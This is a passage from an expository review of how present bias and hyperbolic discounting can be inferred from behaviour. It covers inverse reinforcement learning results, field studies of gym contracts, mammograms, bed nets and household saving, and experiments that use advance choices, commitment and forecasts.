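Chan and colleagues' result is consistent with the proofs that behaviour does not determine the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument does not apply, because the observer knows how the agent plans. Skalse and Abate's theorems do cover observers with this knowledge, but they apply to the set of all possible reward functions. Chan and colleagues consider only a short list, which leaves out most of the alternatives that would produce the same behaviour.

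If the list did include both pairs of payoffs from the earlier leaving example (10 and 8, or 20 and 48), the person's choice would never change the relative probability of the two pairs, even for an observer with a perfect model of the bias, because the person would behave the same way under either pair. An observer can use biased behaviour to distinguish some rewards that rational behaviour would leave indistinguishable, but only if those rewards lead the biased person to behave differently.

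One of the eight biases is called hyperbolic discounting, but it does not produce time inconsistency. In that model, a reward worth V is worth V/(1+kV) one step earlier. Each step of delay therefore adds k to 1/V, whatever the size of the reward. Delaying two rewards by the same amount never changes which is worth more, so the model can't reproduce the standard reversal with $100 and $110.

The short-sighted agents come closer to time-inconsistent behaviour. An agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead can change its plan when a new reward comes into range, much like Lattimore and Hutter's agent that keeps postponing its prize. The driving result is therefore better evidence about time-inconsistent agents than the result for the agents called hyperbolic.

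### Inferring discounting when the rewards are known

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, reverse the usual problem by giving the observer the reward function and asking for the discount function. They use

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/β₀)^α₀,

which is ordinary hyperbolic discounting when α₀ = 1. It also has an interpretation in terms of risk. Suppose the opportunity to earn rewards may end at any moment, at a constant rate that the agent doesn't know. The longer the opportunity lasts, the lower the agent's estimate of this rate, which is α₀/(β₀ + t) at time t. With α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 1, the estimate falls from 2 at the start to 0.2 after nine units of time.

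In one simulated task, the agent has an income that it can either spend for an immediate reward or invest to earn interest. It spends at first, because the task may soon end, and invests later, when that seems less likely. In the other task, the agent moves along a line between a small reward nearby and a larger one further away, and goes to the small reward first.

The observer records when the agent switches from one action to another. Both actions should have the same value at that moment, so the algorithm searches for the α₀ and β₀ that minimise the difference. Schultheis and colleagues added noise to the switching times and evaluated a grid of parameter values for each task. The fit was best near the true values, and the slopes mostly pointed towards them, but they do not report how far off the final estimates were.

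The agents are also resolute rather than time-inconsistent in the sense used here, because they measure time from the start of the task and planned from the outset to switch from spending to investing. A naive agent with the same discount function would restart its discounting at every moment and make the same choice whenever its balance and the interest rate were the same. It would keep spending where the resolute agent switched to investing. The method therefore depends on knowing how the agent plans and when it started measuring time.

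The experiments do not cover ordinary hyperbolic discounting. The tasks have no fixed end, and Schultheis and colleagues prove that the total value in such tasks can become infinite when α₀ is at or below 1.

### Recent algorithms

To infer rewards, an algorithm has to work out how an agent would behave under each of many guesses about those rewards. The calculation is hard for time-inconsistent agents, especially sophisticated ones, because their present choices depend on their later ones. Evans and Peysakhovich each used grids small enough to make this feasible.

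*Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on calculating equilibria for continuous-time problems as very limited. These equilibria are between the agent's present and future selves, and they correspond to sophisticated planning.

Researchers have simulated resolute agents on larger problems. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, an agent with hyperbolic discounting played 50 Atari games. It did better in 33 of them when it kept its initial discount weights than when it restarted its discounting at every step, with an average improvement of about 16 percent. Both versions of the agent had access to the elapsed time, so that information alone does not explain the gain.

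*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the inverse problem under hyperbolic discounting. The studies described here share no benchmark, so it is difficult to say how much methods have improved. Among them, Shah and colleagues report the most direct scores for hyperbolic discounters. On small artificial grids, the scores were 91 to 99 percent when the observer was given many of the rewards and 76 to 88 percent when it was given none.

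### Agents that are still learning

The simulated agents above all know what they like, but people often have to find out, and their choices may change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who watches many kinds of films before discovering a taste for thrillers. An observer who assumes that this viewer knew their tastes from the start will misjudge what they enjoy.

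Learning can look like present bias. Suppose a consistent person with γ = 0.9 buys a gym membership in the belief that exercise costs 16 and brings benefits of 30 a step later. The person exercises once, finds that it costs 30, and stops going because the discounted benefits are worth only 27. An observer sees someone buy a membership and then fail to use it, as the naive hyperbolic discounter does, even though this person stopped because of new information and not because the moment of exercise had come closer.

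Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove what an observer can infer from two kinds of learner. The first is a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. The observer can find the best action by assuming that it is the learner's most recent one. In a repeated choice among the same options, the observer's total shortfall is then at most 1 more than the upper limit on the learner's total shortfall. However, no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards from such a learner, even approximately.

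The second kind of learner makes softmax choices based on estimates that approach the true rewards. Once the sum of the rewards is fixed, the observer can recover the sizes of the rewards from how often the learner chooses each option.

These theorems assume no discounting, and the first does not extend to a naive hyperbolic discounter. In the original gym problem, the naive person who chooses without noise ends every round with −1 when 13 was available. If this continues, the total shortfall grows by 14 each round, so the average per round never shrinks. An observer who copied the person's latest choices would keep buying memberships and going home. To use the guarantee, the observer must already know that the person will eventually settle on what is best for them.

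Observing people for longer may help to distinguish the two explanations. The person who discovered that exercise has a disutility of 30 will not buy another membership, while a naive discounter will keep buying them. But the discounter may also learn to predict their own changes of mind and become sophisticated. Both people then stop buying memberships, although only the discounter would pay for a contract that forced them to exercise.

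The rewards may also change. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* mentions shifting preferences, conditions and task requirements as reasons to let rewards vary over time. Someone who gives up the gym may have stopped caring about fitness. If the observer allows for this possibility as well, a single abandoned plan is even weaker evidence of present bias.

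## Estimates from people's recorded behaviour

Researchers cannot check estimates from field records against a known reward function, but these records cover people spending their own money over months or years. The recorded choices are not enough to estimate present bias, so researchers have added a second decision by the same people, a variable assumed to affect only the future, or people's own statements about what they expect.

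### Gym contracts and attendance

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) combined the billing and attendance records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England from April 1997 to February 2001. At two of the clubs, people could buy a ten-visit pass for $100 or pay a monthly fee, usually $70 to $85, which renewed automatically until they cancelled. They could also pay ten monthly fees in advance for a one-year membership that did not renew automatically. Staff swiped monthly and annual members' cards at every visit.

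People choose a gym contract before they exercise, so their choice reflects how often they expect to go, while entry swipes record how often they actually go. Suppose a member pays $75 a month and goes four times. Four $10 passes would have cost $40, and this comparison doesn't require an estimate of how much the member likes exercise. A time-consistent person who correctly foresees their attendance and cares only about exercise and money should choose the monthly contract only if they expect to go at least 7.5 times a month.

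The 866 members who chose a monthly contract and paid at least $70 a month went to the gym an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months, paying $17.27 per visit. Eighty percent of them would have paid less with passes. Those who joined before October 1997 spent an average of $1,423 over their whole membership, $614 more than they would have spent with passes. An observer who saw only the contracts and assumed that members correctly predicted their own attendance would have concluded that monthly members went at least twice a week. An IRL algorithm with the same assumption would overestimate how much they liked going to the gym.

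These figures are hard to reconcile with consistent preferences and correct beliefs, but they do not establish present bias. A sophisticated present-biased person might choose the flat fee deliberately, because their later self is more likely to go if each visit is free. To distinguish this person from a naive one, DellaVigna and Malmendier looked at how long members took to cancel.

On average, monthly members who had paid no joining fee stayed enrolled for 2.31 full months after their last visit, at a cost of $187. These members had little reason to stay enrolled just to avoid a fee for rejoining.

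DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long each type of person should delay. Suppose a member would save $1 a day by cancelling, and on one day in five the effort of cancelling is equivalent to $10 or less. If the member cancels on the first such day, the delay averages four days. If the member prefers to wait even then, waiting can save at most $10 of effort, so at $1 a day the expected delay cannot exceed 10 days. For a sophisticated member with β = 0.8, $10 of effort today counts as much as $12.50 later, so the limit rises to 12.5 days. Both limits are far below the delay in the data.

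A naive member can wait much longer, because every day they expect to cancel soon. DellaVigna and Malmendier assume that the effort of cancelling averages $15, with a standard deviation of $2. A naive member with β = 0.7 then cancels only when the effort falls below about $10.80, which happens on fewer than 2 days in 100. The model predicts a delay of about two months, which matches the data. It also roughly matches the share of members who waited at least four months, which was a fifth.

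The value 0.7 depends on how much the effort varies from day to day, which billing records do not show. If its standard deviation were $4, easy days would come more often and the same member would cancel after about 11 days. A two-month delay would then require a β of about 0.47. DellaVigna and Malmendier acknowledge that the naive model no longer matches the data when the effort varies much more than they assume.

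Renewal patterns also fit naivety. Members who started with a monthly contract were 17 percent more likely to be enrolled after 14 months than those who started with an annual one. This is surprising, because the monthly members had paid extra for the right to cancel and the annual members had gone to the gym about 10 percent more often in the early months. A monthly contract continues until the member cancels, so someone who keeps putting that off stays enrolled, whereas an annual contract ends automatically. Forgetting to cancel could have the same effect, but it does not explain why people chose such an expensive contract.

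DellaVigna and Malmendier also interviewed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall. Those who went to a gym expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, more than twice the average of 4.17 visits at the New England clubs. This supports the idea that people overestimate their attendance, but the forecasts and the visits come from different people, so asking the club members would have been a much better test.

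The strongest objection is that people with no present bias may overestimate how efficient they will be. Someone who underestimates how hard it will be to fit in gym visits and paperwork would choose the same contract, miss the same visits and cancel equally late. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that both explanations predict this behaviour. They also found that members who paid more per visit tended to cancel later, with a correlation of about 0.19. This suggests a common cause, but it could be overconfidence about either self-control or efficiency. A member who overestimated their efficiency, like the earlier gym-goer who found exercise harder than expected, may be right to skip visits.

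Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings. DellaVigna and Malmendier could at least rule out ignorance of the cheaper option for 1,566 monthly members, whose health insurer's offer listed both a discounted membership and a fee of $6 per visit. These members chose the membership and paid an average of $10.31 per visit.

### Mammograms and a disputed proof

The gym study calibrates β to fit a few averages. Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, instead try to estimate present bias and naivety directly from women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram. Besides the usual β and δ, their model has a third time-preference parameter, β̃, which is the present bias a woman expects her later selves to have. She is sophisticated if β̃ equals β, fully naive if it equals 1, and partially naive if it lies in between.

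Fang and Wang rely on exclusion restrictions to separate tastes from discounting. For instance, a family history of breast cancer could work if it made early detection more valuable without changing how unpleasant the screening appointment was. It would not work if it also made the appointment more frightening, because a woman might stay away out of fear and look as though she cared little about her future health.

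Fang and Wang claimed that four or more restrictions were enough to identify every parameter for almost all data sets that the model could generate. Their argument compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Suppose there are eight situations, made up of four levels of health, each with or without a family history. The choice probabilities give one equation for each situation, and assuming that family history does not affect the immediate reward gives four more, for a total of twelve. There are eleven unknowns, which are the eight rewards for having a mammogram, plus β, β̃ and δ.

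Twelve equations in eleven unknowns usually have no solution. If the model generated the data, however, the true parameters must be a solution, and Fang and Wang concluded that this solution is the only one.

Abbring and Daljord (2019) showed in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* that this conclusion does not follow. The theorem used in the argument implies that the equations have no solution for almost all conceivable data. Data generated by the model are among the exceptions, and the theorem implies nothing about how many solutions the equations have for them.

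One of their examples has three equations and two unknowns, but each equation contains only the sum of the unknowns. If the three values for that sum were picked at random, they would almost never agree, and the equations would have no solution. When the values do agree, every pair of numbers with that sum is a solution. Under Fang and Wang's definition, the two unknowns would count as identified, although no one could work them out from the equations.

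Abbring and Daljord therefore call the main identification claim void. It is technically true, but only because it does not apply to any data that the model can generate. They also found that the proof was incomplete, since Fang and Wang had not checked a condition that the theorem requires. Checking it would not have fixed the argument, because the theorem has no bearing on identification even if the condition holds.

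The comment does not show that the parameters are unidentified. Abbring and Daljord describe the partly naive case as an open question. Abbring and colleagues later suggested that Fang and Wang's model might be identified. They also said that their own results supported the identification of a 2017 study by Chan, which used similar restrictions to study present bias in decisions about welfare benefits. Fang commented on drafts of the criticism, but he and Wang do not appear to have published a reply.

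A correct proof that covers almost all cases might still leave out the important ones. Abbring and Daljord give an example from research on how prices reflect the characteristics of goods, where a result of this kind does not cover the special case at the centre of most applied work. Without a proof that covers the model they are estimating, researchers cannot be sure that only one combination of present bias and naivety fits the data. If several fit equally well, the reported one may depend on where the computer's search began.

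### Beliefs and contracts for bed nets

Aprajit Mahajan, Christian Michel and Alessandro Tarozzi, whose proof for partly naive people was mentioned earlier, used a three-period model to study demand for insecticide-treated bed nets. Their data included households' beliefs and choices of contract, which purchase records normally lack.

Differences in beliefs can provide the variation in future payoffs that an exclusion restriction requires. Suppose two households both value avoiding malaria next season at 40. One believes that a bed net lowers its risk by 30 percentage points and the other by 20, so the expected benefits are 12 and 8. If the net costs both households the same today, the value of buying it differs between them by 4βδ. A difference of 2.4 in the log odds of buying would imply that βδ is 0.6.

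Without the stated beliefs, a researcher would probably assume that households know the true risks. If the true reductions were 27 and 20 points, the benefits would appear to differ by only 2.8, and the same purchases would imply a βδ of 0.86. Asking people what they believe removes this error only if their answers are accurate and unrelated to their tastes. A household that especially fears malaria might both overstate the benefit of a net and value avoiding the disease more.

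People's choice of contract can show whether they foresee their own present bias. The insecticide on an ordinary treated net wears off, so the owner has to re-treat it. A present-biased household may plan to do this when it buys the net, but put it off when the time comes.

| Household | Pays extra for a contract that guarantees the second treatment | Treats the net again without the contract |
|---|---|---|
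| Time-consistent | No | Yes |
| Present-biased and naive | No | No |
| Present-biased and sophisticated | Yes | No |

The two columns together are enough to tell all three types apart, but neither is enough alone. The pattern depends on a second decision that the household has yet to make when it buys the net, so the model needs more than two periods.

This interpretation still depends on ruling out other explanations. A time-consistent household might choose the guaranteed treatment because it expects the price to rise, or because it does not want to have to remember the treatment later. Another might fail to treat its net because it unexpectedly ran short of money. Partial naivety also complicates the interpretation, because a household that foresees only some of its bias might pay a little for the contract, but less than it would need to.

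### Saving and borrowing over a lifetime

Economists have also estimated present bias from household finances, most prominently in work on life-cycle saving by David Laibson and co-authors. They start by observing that many households save patiently for retirement while borrowing at high interest on credit cards.

Suppose a household can borrow at 15 percent and save for retirement at 5 percent, and that an extra dollar is equally useful to it in every year. If the household discounts exponentially, with a yearly discount factor γ, it borrows only if 1.15γ is less than 1, which requires γ below 0.87. It saves only if 1.05γ is more than 1, which requires γ above 0.95, so no single discount factor can explain both decisions.

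Quasi-hyperbolic discounting can explain why a household borrows on a credit card at 15% interest while saving for retirement at a 5% return. With one-year periods, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.98, repaying $1.15 next year feels like a cost of 0.7 × 0.98 × 1.15 = $0.79 today, so borrowing a dollar is attractive. Saving a dollar for retirement in 30 years is also attractive, because it feels like a gain of 0.7 × (0.98 × 1.05)³⁰, or about $1.65, today. Present bias reduces the value of the retirement saving only once, while the return accumulates every year. Paying off the card would earn more than the retirement account, but it would make it easier to borrow again next year. A sophisticated household, which foresees its own present bias, may therefore prefer an account that it cannot easily touch.

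DellaVigna and Malmendier report that Laibson and co-authors (2004), Paserman (2004), and Shui and Ausubel (2004) estimated β to be between 0.5 and 0.8 from field data. This range is wide enough that, with one-year periods and δ = 0.98, a household would borrow at interest rates up to about 28 percent if β = 0.8 and up to about 104 percent if β = 0.5.

The main difficulty is that researchers have to assume how useful a dollar is to a household at different times. If a household loses income for a few months, a dollar might be worth 1.5 times as much to it now as it will be next year. Even an exponential discounter with γ = 0.97 would then borrow at 15 percent, because the $1.15 it repays next year counts for only 1.12 after discounting, compared with 1.5 for the dollar it borrows. A life-cycle model can allow for uncertain income, but the researcher still has to specify how much a fall in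 spending hurts. Employer contributions and tax relief also make retirement saving more attractive than the interest rate alone suggests, so leaving them out can make a household look more patient in the long run than it is.

### Route recommendations

The Google Maps study mentioned at the start (Barnes et al., 2024) used IRL for a different purpose, to recommend routes. It inferred from travellers' recorded trips how they weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

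Rawat and Rust describe the study within the standard framework, which uses one constant discount factor and has no separate parameter for present bias. Exponential discounting hardly matters over a single trip. A discount factor of 0.95 per year reduces the value of something an hour away by about 6 parts in a million. But people might still give too much weight to the next few minutes.

Suppose one route starts with a steep hill and the other ends in heavy traffic. A driver with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 has a disutility of 4 for the hill and 5 for the traffic. At departure, the driver discounts the traffic to 3, and so usually takes the route without the hill. A time-consistent driver with a disutility of 4 for the hill and 3 for the traffic makes the same choice. If both choose by a softmax rule with a noise parameter of 1, both avoid the hill 73 percent of the time.

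The two drivers' choices differ only when made in advance. On the previous evening, the first driver discounts both disutilities equally, to 2.4 for the hill and 3 for the traffic, and prefers the hill. The second driver always prefers to avoid the hill. A model that assumes consistency would infer that neither driver minds traffic very much.

The reported improvement of 16 to 24 percent in route quality does not show whether this description is right. Recommending the traffic route to both drivers scores well whether quality means agreement with the routes people take or satisfaction at the moment of departure. More trips would not help, because both explanations predict the same choices at departure. The 110 million trips allow precise estimates of those choices, but to detect the reversal, researchers would also need to know which route the same people would choose in advance for a later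 trip.

The distinction may not matter much for a route planner, but it matters more when researchers use inferred preferences to judge whether a policy makes people better off. Rawat and Rust cite a model by Gillingham and co-authors (2022) of car ownership in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The model predicts that lowering this tax and raising the tax on fuel would reduce carbon dioxide emissions, increase revenue and benefit most citizens. If Denmark made this change, the government could check the first two predictions against later records. Judging the third would still require a view of what car buyers really want, and a buyer's choice of car might not reveal this if present bias leads the buyer to give too little weight to future fuel costs.

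### What the records can establish

Abbring and colleagues argue that exclusion restrictions poorly capture preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias. They suggest looking instead at whether people will restrict their own future choices for no immediate benefit. They cite DellaVigna and Malmendier's gym study as an example of work that treats this demand for commitment as evidence of sophisticated present bias. But that study's own analysis points more towards naivety, because sophisticated members would have cancelled much sooner. Abbring and colleagues knew of no work that had formally used demand for commitment to identify a dynamic discrete choice model.

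Field records are most convincing when they show a costly mistake without requiring a theory of people's tastes. The gym members lost hundreds of dollars over months of real decisions, and their preference for exercise cannot explain why they paid more than necessary for the same visits. Estimating β from such a mistake requires a further assumption, for example about how much the effort of cancelling varies or how badly a household needs money in a difficult month, and the records used for the estimate usually cannot show whether that assumption is true.

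## Experiments that ask people to choose in advance, commit or predict

Field records usually show what people did on the day, but not what they would have chosen for that day a week earlier. Experimenters can ask the same person to choose at both times. They can also ask people to predict their later choice, or offer them a way to commit in advance.

### What an advance choice adds

In the exercise example, exercising costs 8 on the day and brings a benefit of 10 one day later. Someone with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 and someone with β = 1 and δ = 0.6 both value it at −2 when the moment comes, so both exercise 12 percent of the time. Now suppose each of them has to make a binding decision today about whether to exercise tomorrow. The cost is one day away and the benefit two days away:

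- With β = 0.6 and δ = 1, exercising is worth 0.6 × (−8) + 0.6 × 10 = 1.2.
- With β = 1 and δ = 0.6, it is worth 0.6 × (−8) + 0.36 × 10 = −1.2.

Without noise, the present-biased person signs up and the consistent person declines. With the same softmax noise as before, the present-biased person signs up 77 percent of the time and the consistent person 23 percent. About ten advance choices would therefore usually tell them apart, but same-day choices would not, however many were observed.

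For a consistent person, the advance value is δ times the value on the day, so the two have the same sign whatever the cost and benefit are. An observer can therefore detect a reversal without knowing how much the person dislikes exercise. To estimate β and δ separately, the observer can combine the advance choice with the earlier experiment that raised the benefit. That experiment shows βδ is 0.6, and the same-day choices then imply a cost of 8. The advance value is 0.6 × (10δ − 8), which equals 1.2 only if δ is 1.

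Advance choices can also reveal rewards when the discount function is already known. In the earlier leaving example, a person with d(t) = 1/(1+t) behaves identically on the day whether leaving pays 10 and waiting pays 8, or leaving pays 20 and waiting pays 48. Two steps before the choice, the discounted value of leaving minus that of waiting is 2 with the smaller payoffs and −1.3 with the larger ones. If this gap is 8 on the day and 2 in advance, the payoffs must be 10 and 8. Advance choices are informative here because a hyperbolic discounter's preferences can reverse over time, whereas an exponential discounter's advance gap would be γ² times the gap on the day and so would add no information. Skalse and Abate's theorems concern only behaviour at the moment of action, so they do not rule out this solution or establish how many advance choices a longer problem would need.

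To tell whether people foresee changing their minds, an observer must ask them to predict their later choice or offer them a way to commit in advance. An advance choice alone does not show this.

| Person | Binding choice today about tomorrow | Forecast of an unrestricted choice tomorrow | Would pay to be committed to exercise | Unrestricted choice tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, β = 1, δ = 0.6 | Decline | Decline | No | Decline |
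| Naive, β = 0.6, δ = 1 | Exercise | Exercise | No | Decline |
| Sophisticated, β = 0.6, δ = 1 | Exercise | Decline | Yes, up to 1.2 | Decline |

The advance choice must be binding with at least some probability. If the observer only asks people what they plan to do, a sophisticated person may answer by predicting their later choice, and so be indistinguishable from someone with time-consistent preferences.

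A single forecast also reveals little about partial naivety. Let β̂ be the present bias a person expects to have tomorrow. With δ = 1, they predict they will exercise if 10β̂ is more than 8, so the forecast shows only whether β̂ is above or below 0.8. Someone with β̂ = 0.7 would predict exercising if the benefit were 12, but not if it were 10. Experimenters therefore ask for forecasts at several levels of payment.

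### Choices between dated payments

The standard reversal with $100 and $110 compares two answers given on the same day. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested whether such answers predict a change of mind when the later date arrives. He distinguished three properties of a person's preferences:

- They are *stationary* if the ranking of two payments depends on the time between them and not on how far away both are.
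- They are *time-invariant* if the person judges a payment with a given delay in the same way on every calendar date.
- They are *time-consistent* if the person ranks the same dated payments in the same way whenever they are asked.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Hyperbolic discounting combines time invariance with non-stationary preferences, so a hyperbolic discounter must be time-inconsistent. But a person whose preferences also depend on the calendar date can show the standard preference reversal and still keep to every plan.

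Halevy's participants were first-year students at the University of British Columbia who attended weekly tutorials, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. They chose between an immediate $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and between $100 in four weeks and the same range of amounts in five weeks. Four weeks later, they made the second set of choices again, with the $100 now available immediately. They made similar choices for $10. A coin toss decided whether their original or their later choices about weeks four and five determined the payment.

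Of the 117 participants in the main experiment, 56 made the same choices about those payments both times. For the $100 lists, the results were as follows:

| Choices | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Time-consistent and stationary | 41 |
| Time-consistent but not stationary | 15 |
| Inconsistent but stationary | 25 |
| Inconsistent, not stationary, time-invariant | 12 |
| Inconsistent, with neither of the other properties | 24 |

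An observer with only the first day's answers would have misclassified 40 people. These were the 15 who looked inconsistent but weren't and the 25 who looked consistent but later changed their minds. Twelve people fit the combination of properties that hyperbolic discounting requires, and only three of those were biased toward the present. A second experiment with 59 people, which paid according to the later choices alone, gave similar results. In that experiment, 25 people were consistent and five fit the hyperbolic pattern.

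These classifications require exact agreement between answers on a list with $1 steps, so a small slip can make a consistent person look inconsistent. When Halevy counted answers one step apart as consistent, the consistent share in the main experiment rose from 48 percent to almost 60 percent. Of the 61 people who were inconsistent by the strict measure, 37 became more impatient when the payment was due, which is not significantly more than half.

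Halevy suggests two explanations that do not involve present bias. A student who doubts that the experimenter will return with the money may prefer $100 today, but be willing to wait an extra week if the payment is already a month away. If the experimenter does return, the student has no reason to change the plan. Other students may run short of cash. In the main experiment, 25 people took every immediate payment on at least one of the $100 lists, and 21 of them made different choices on different dates.

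Choices about money are also hard to interpret because people can borrow and save. Someone with savings who wants to spend $100 today can choose $105 next week and withdraw $100 from the bank in the meantime. Their choice would reflect interest rates rather than when they want to consume. However, people do not seem to use these opportunities fully. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) asked 75 people to divide cash payments between dates and estimated a yearly discount rate of between 40 and 140 percent, which is above ordinary credit-card rates. They found almost no present bias, estimating β at 0.974 using all the choices and 0.988 using only those with a three-week delay.

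Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea have argued that choices can also look hyperbolic because people find delayed payments hard to value. Suppose a person wants to discount by 5 percent a month but is unsure of the arithmetic, and so values a delayed payment at halfway between the correct value and half of the payment. Immediate payments are easy to value, so the person values them in full.

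This person values $110 in one month at about $80, so they prefer $100 today. They value $100 in twelve months at $52 and $110 in thirteen months at $56, so they plan to wait for the $110. When the year is up, they take the $100. The advance choice reveals the reversal, but the cause is a calculation error, not a desire for immediate rewards. An experimenter can check this by asking the same person to value a payment that shrinks by 5 percent several times but arrives today. If they make the same mistake, impatience can't be the reason.

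### Choices about work

Experiments with effort avoid some of these problems, because people cannot deposit work in a bank as they can money. Augenblick and colleagues recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week experiment with two dull jobs: copying blurry Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris. In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3, with up to 50 in week 2. In week 2, they divided the same tasks again, without being shown their first answers. They made these choices at five exchange rates, which determined whether postponing tasks meant doing more, fewer or the same number later.

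The computer then picked one of the divisions at random, and participants had to carry it out. Everyone who finished all the work received $100 in week 7, so when they did the work did not affect when they were paid. Participants also had to do ten tasks of each job every week before making any decisions. This gave them recent experience of the work and meant nobody could avoid logging in by moving all their tasks to another week.

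The 80 people analysed assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they chose in advance and 24.1 when they chose on the day. The estimated β was 0.89, with a standard error of 0.03, and the results were similar for the two jobs. Of the individuals, 56 percent leaned toward present bias and 29 percent leaned the other way.

To estimate β from a change in tasks, the researchers also need to know how quickly the work becomes more unpleasant. They assume that the unpleasantness of e tasks, on top of the ten compulsory ones, is (e + 10)^γ. Present bias then multiplies the ratio of early to late work, counting the compulsory tasks, by β^(1/(γ−1)). The choices at different exchange rates imply that γ is about 1.59, so a β of 0.89 multiplies the ratio by 0.82. A person who had planned 25 tasks in each week would instead do 21 or 22 now and 28 or 29 later.

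The same change would imply a β of 0.82 if γ were 2, and 0.94 if γ were 1.3. An observer who does not know how unpleasant the work is can therefore see that someone has postponed it, but cannot measure the strength of their present bias without also varying the exchange rate.

Halevy objects that participants made their advance choices in a laboratory and their later choices online, so the setting changed along with the date. He also points out that the advance choices had a 10 percent chance of counting and the later ones a 90 percent chance, and people may treat likely and unlikely consequences differently. When Augenblick and colleagues removed this imbalance in a follow-up, advance and later choices differed significantly only at high interest rates.

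Recent evidence suggests that lotteries of this kind can also hide present bias. In an experiment by Reddinger (2025), workers divided thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days in advance and once when the work was about to start. They showed far more present bias when their choice was certain to take effect. Experiments that carry out one of many choices at random may therefore underestimate present bias in ordinary life, where most decisions take effect.

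Other studies have also found more present bias for effort than for money. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer of experiments in which people divide money or work between dates. The experiments with money often found no statistically significant present bias on average, whereas those with effort tended to find a lower β, significantly below 1.

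It is less clear whether the people who are present-biased about effort are also present-biased about money. Augenblick and colleagues found almost no correlation between a person's β for effort and their β for money. Cerrone and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 in a study of paid online work. But they calculated both measures partly from the same choices, about work done today and paid for later. Random variation in these choices would push the two measures in the same direction and could account for some of the correlation. Until this is resolved, an observer should not assume that it can predict how someone will behave at the gym from their choices about money.

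### When plans change because circumstances change

People also revise plans because they learn something new. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) illustrates this with an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998). When people chose a snack a week ahead, about 50 percent picked a healthy one. On the day, about 20 percent did, and people were far more likely to switch to the unhealthy snack than away from it.

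A population of consistent people could produce these numbers. Suppose that on one day in five a person feels gorged and prefers the healthy snack by 5 units, and on the other days prefers the unhealthy snack by 1. Those who don't yet know how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38 percent of people are in this position and the rest already know, half choose the healthy snack in advance and a fifth choose it on the day. About 30 percent switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way. (Strack and Taubinsky give the number who switch as 38 percent, but a fifth of that group feel gorged and keep the healthy snack.)

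Their main theorem applies when options lie along a line, such as different amounts of work, and a person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If the observer knows the person's full advance ranking, the data could have come from a consistent person unless, for some pair of options, the person's ranking on the day is always the opposite of their advance ranking. A tendency to switch in one direction is therefore not enough to show inconsistency.

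This affects the exercise example too. The person with β = 0.6 signs up in advance but exercises on only 12 percent of days when free to choose. A consistent person for whom exercising is worth −1 on 88 percent of days and 10 on the others would also sign up, because exercising is worth 0.32 on average, and would also exercise on only 12 percent of days when free to choose.

The theorem does not imply that all these explanations are equally likely. But Strack and Taubinsky show that estimates of β can depend heavily on assumptions about what people learn. In their example, a person plans to do half of a task now and half later, but when the time comes does only 45 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across occasions. The disutility of doing a fraction x of the task is x^γ multiplied by a factor that varies randomly from date to date.

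| What the person learns after making the plan | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How costly the work is on both dates | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only how costly it is on the later date | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only how costly it is now | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How costly it is now, which predicts a more extreme cost later | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| How costly it is now, which predicts a less extreme cost later | 0.56 | 0.15 |

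In the first three rows, the costs on the two dates are unrelated. All ten values of β fit the data exactly, and the formulas in Strack and Taubinsky's appendix explain why the values differ. The random costs are skewed, so a few very high costs pull the average above the typical cost. When planning, the person compares averages and divides the work equally. If they then learn only today's cost, it is usually below average, and a consistent person would tend to do more than half the work today. To explain why the person does less, the observer has to infer strong present bias. If the person learns only the later cost, the later date usually looks easier, and even a consistent person would tend to postpone work.

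Augenblick and colleagues' method corresponds to the first row. Its assumption is a natural starting point because it treats both dates alike, but their data do not show that it is true.

In the version of their paper published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky report that an observer can identify time inconsistency when people can put a price on the options. The price has to be in something whose value the news doesn't affect, such as money paid far in the future. In the exercise example, the observer could ask how much the person would have to receive in three months to be willing to exercise. Suppose β = 0.6 and δ = 1. Asked in advance, the person would pay up to 2 to exercise, because −8 + 10 − 2 = 0. On the day, they would need to receive about 3.3, because −8 + 0.6 × (10 + 3.3) is about 0.

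Even when costs vary, the observer can compare average prices without knowing what the person learned in between. If the cost is equally likely to be 4 or 12, the person would pay 3.3 when it is 4 and demand 10 when it is 12, so the average demand is still 3.3. A consistent person with δ = 1 and the same costs would also demand different amounts on different days, but would still be willing to pay 2 on average.

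This assumes that the person's expectations are right on average. A consistent person who expected exercise to take 8 units of effort but found that it usually took 13.3 would give the same answers as the present-biased person. Observing them for longer may help tell them apart, as with the earlier gym-goer who found exercise harder than expected, because only the present-biased person would keep signing up.

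### Forecasts scored against behaviour

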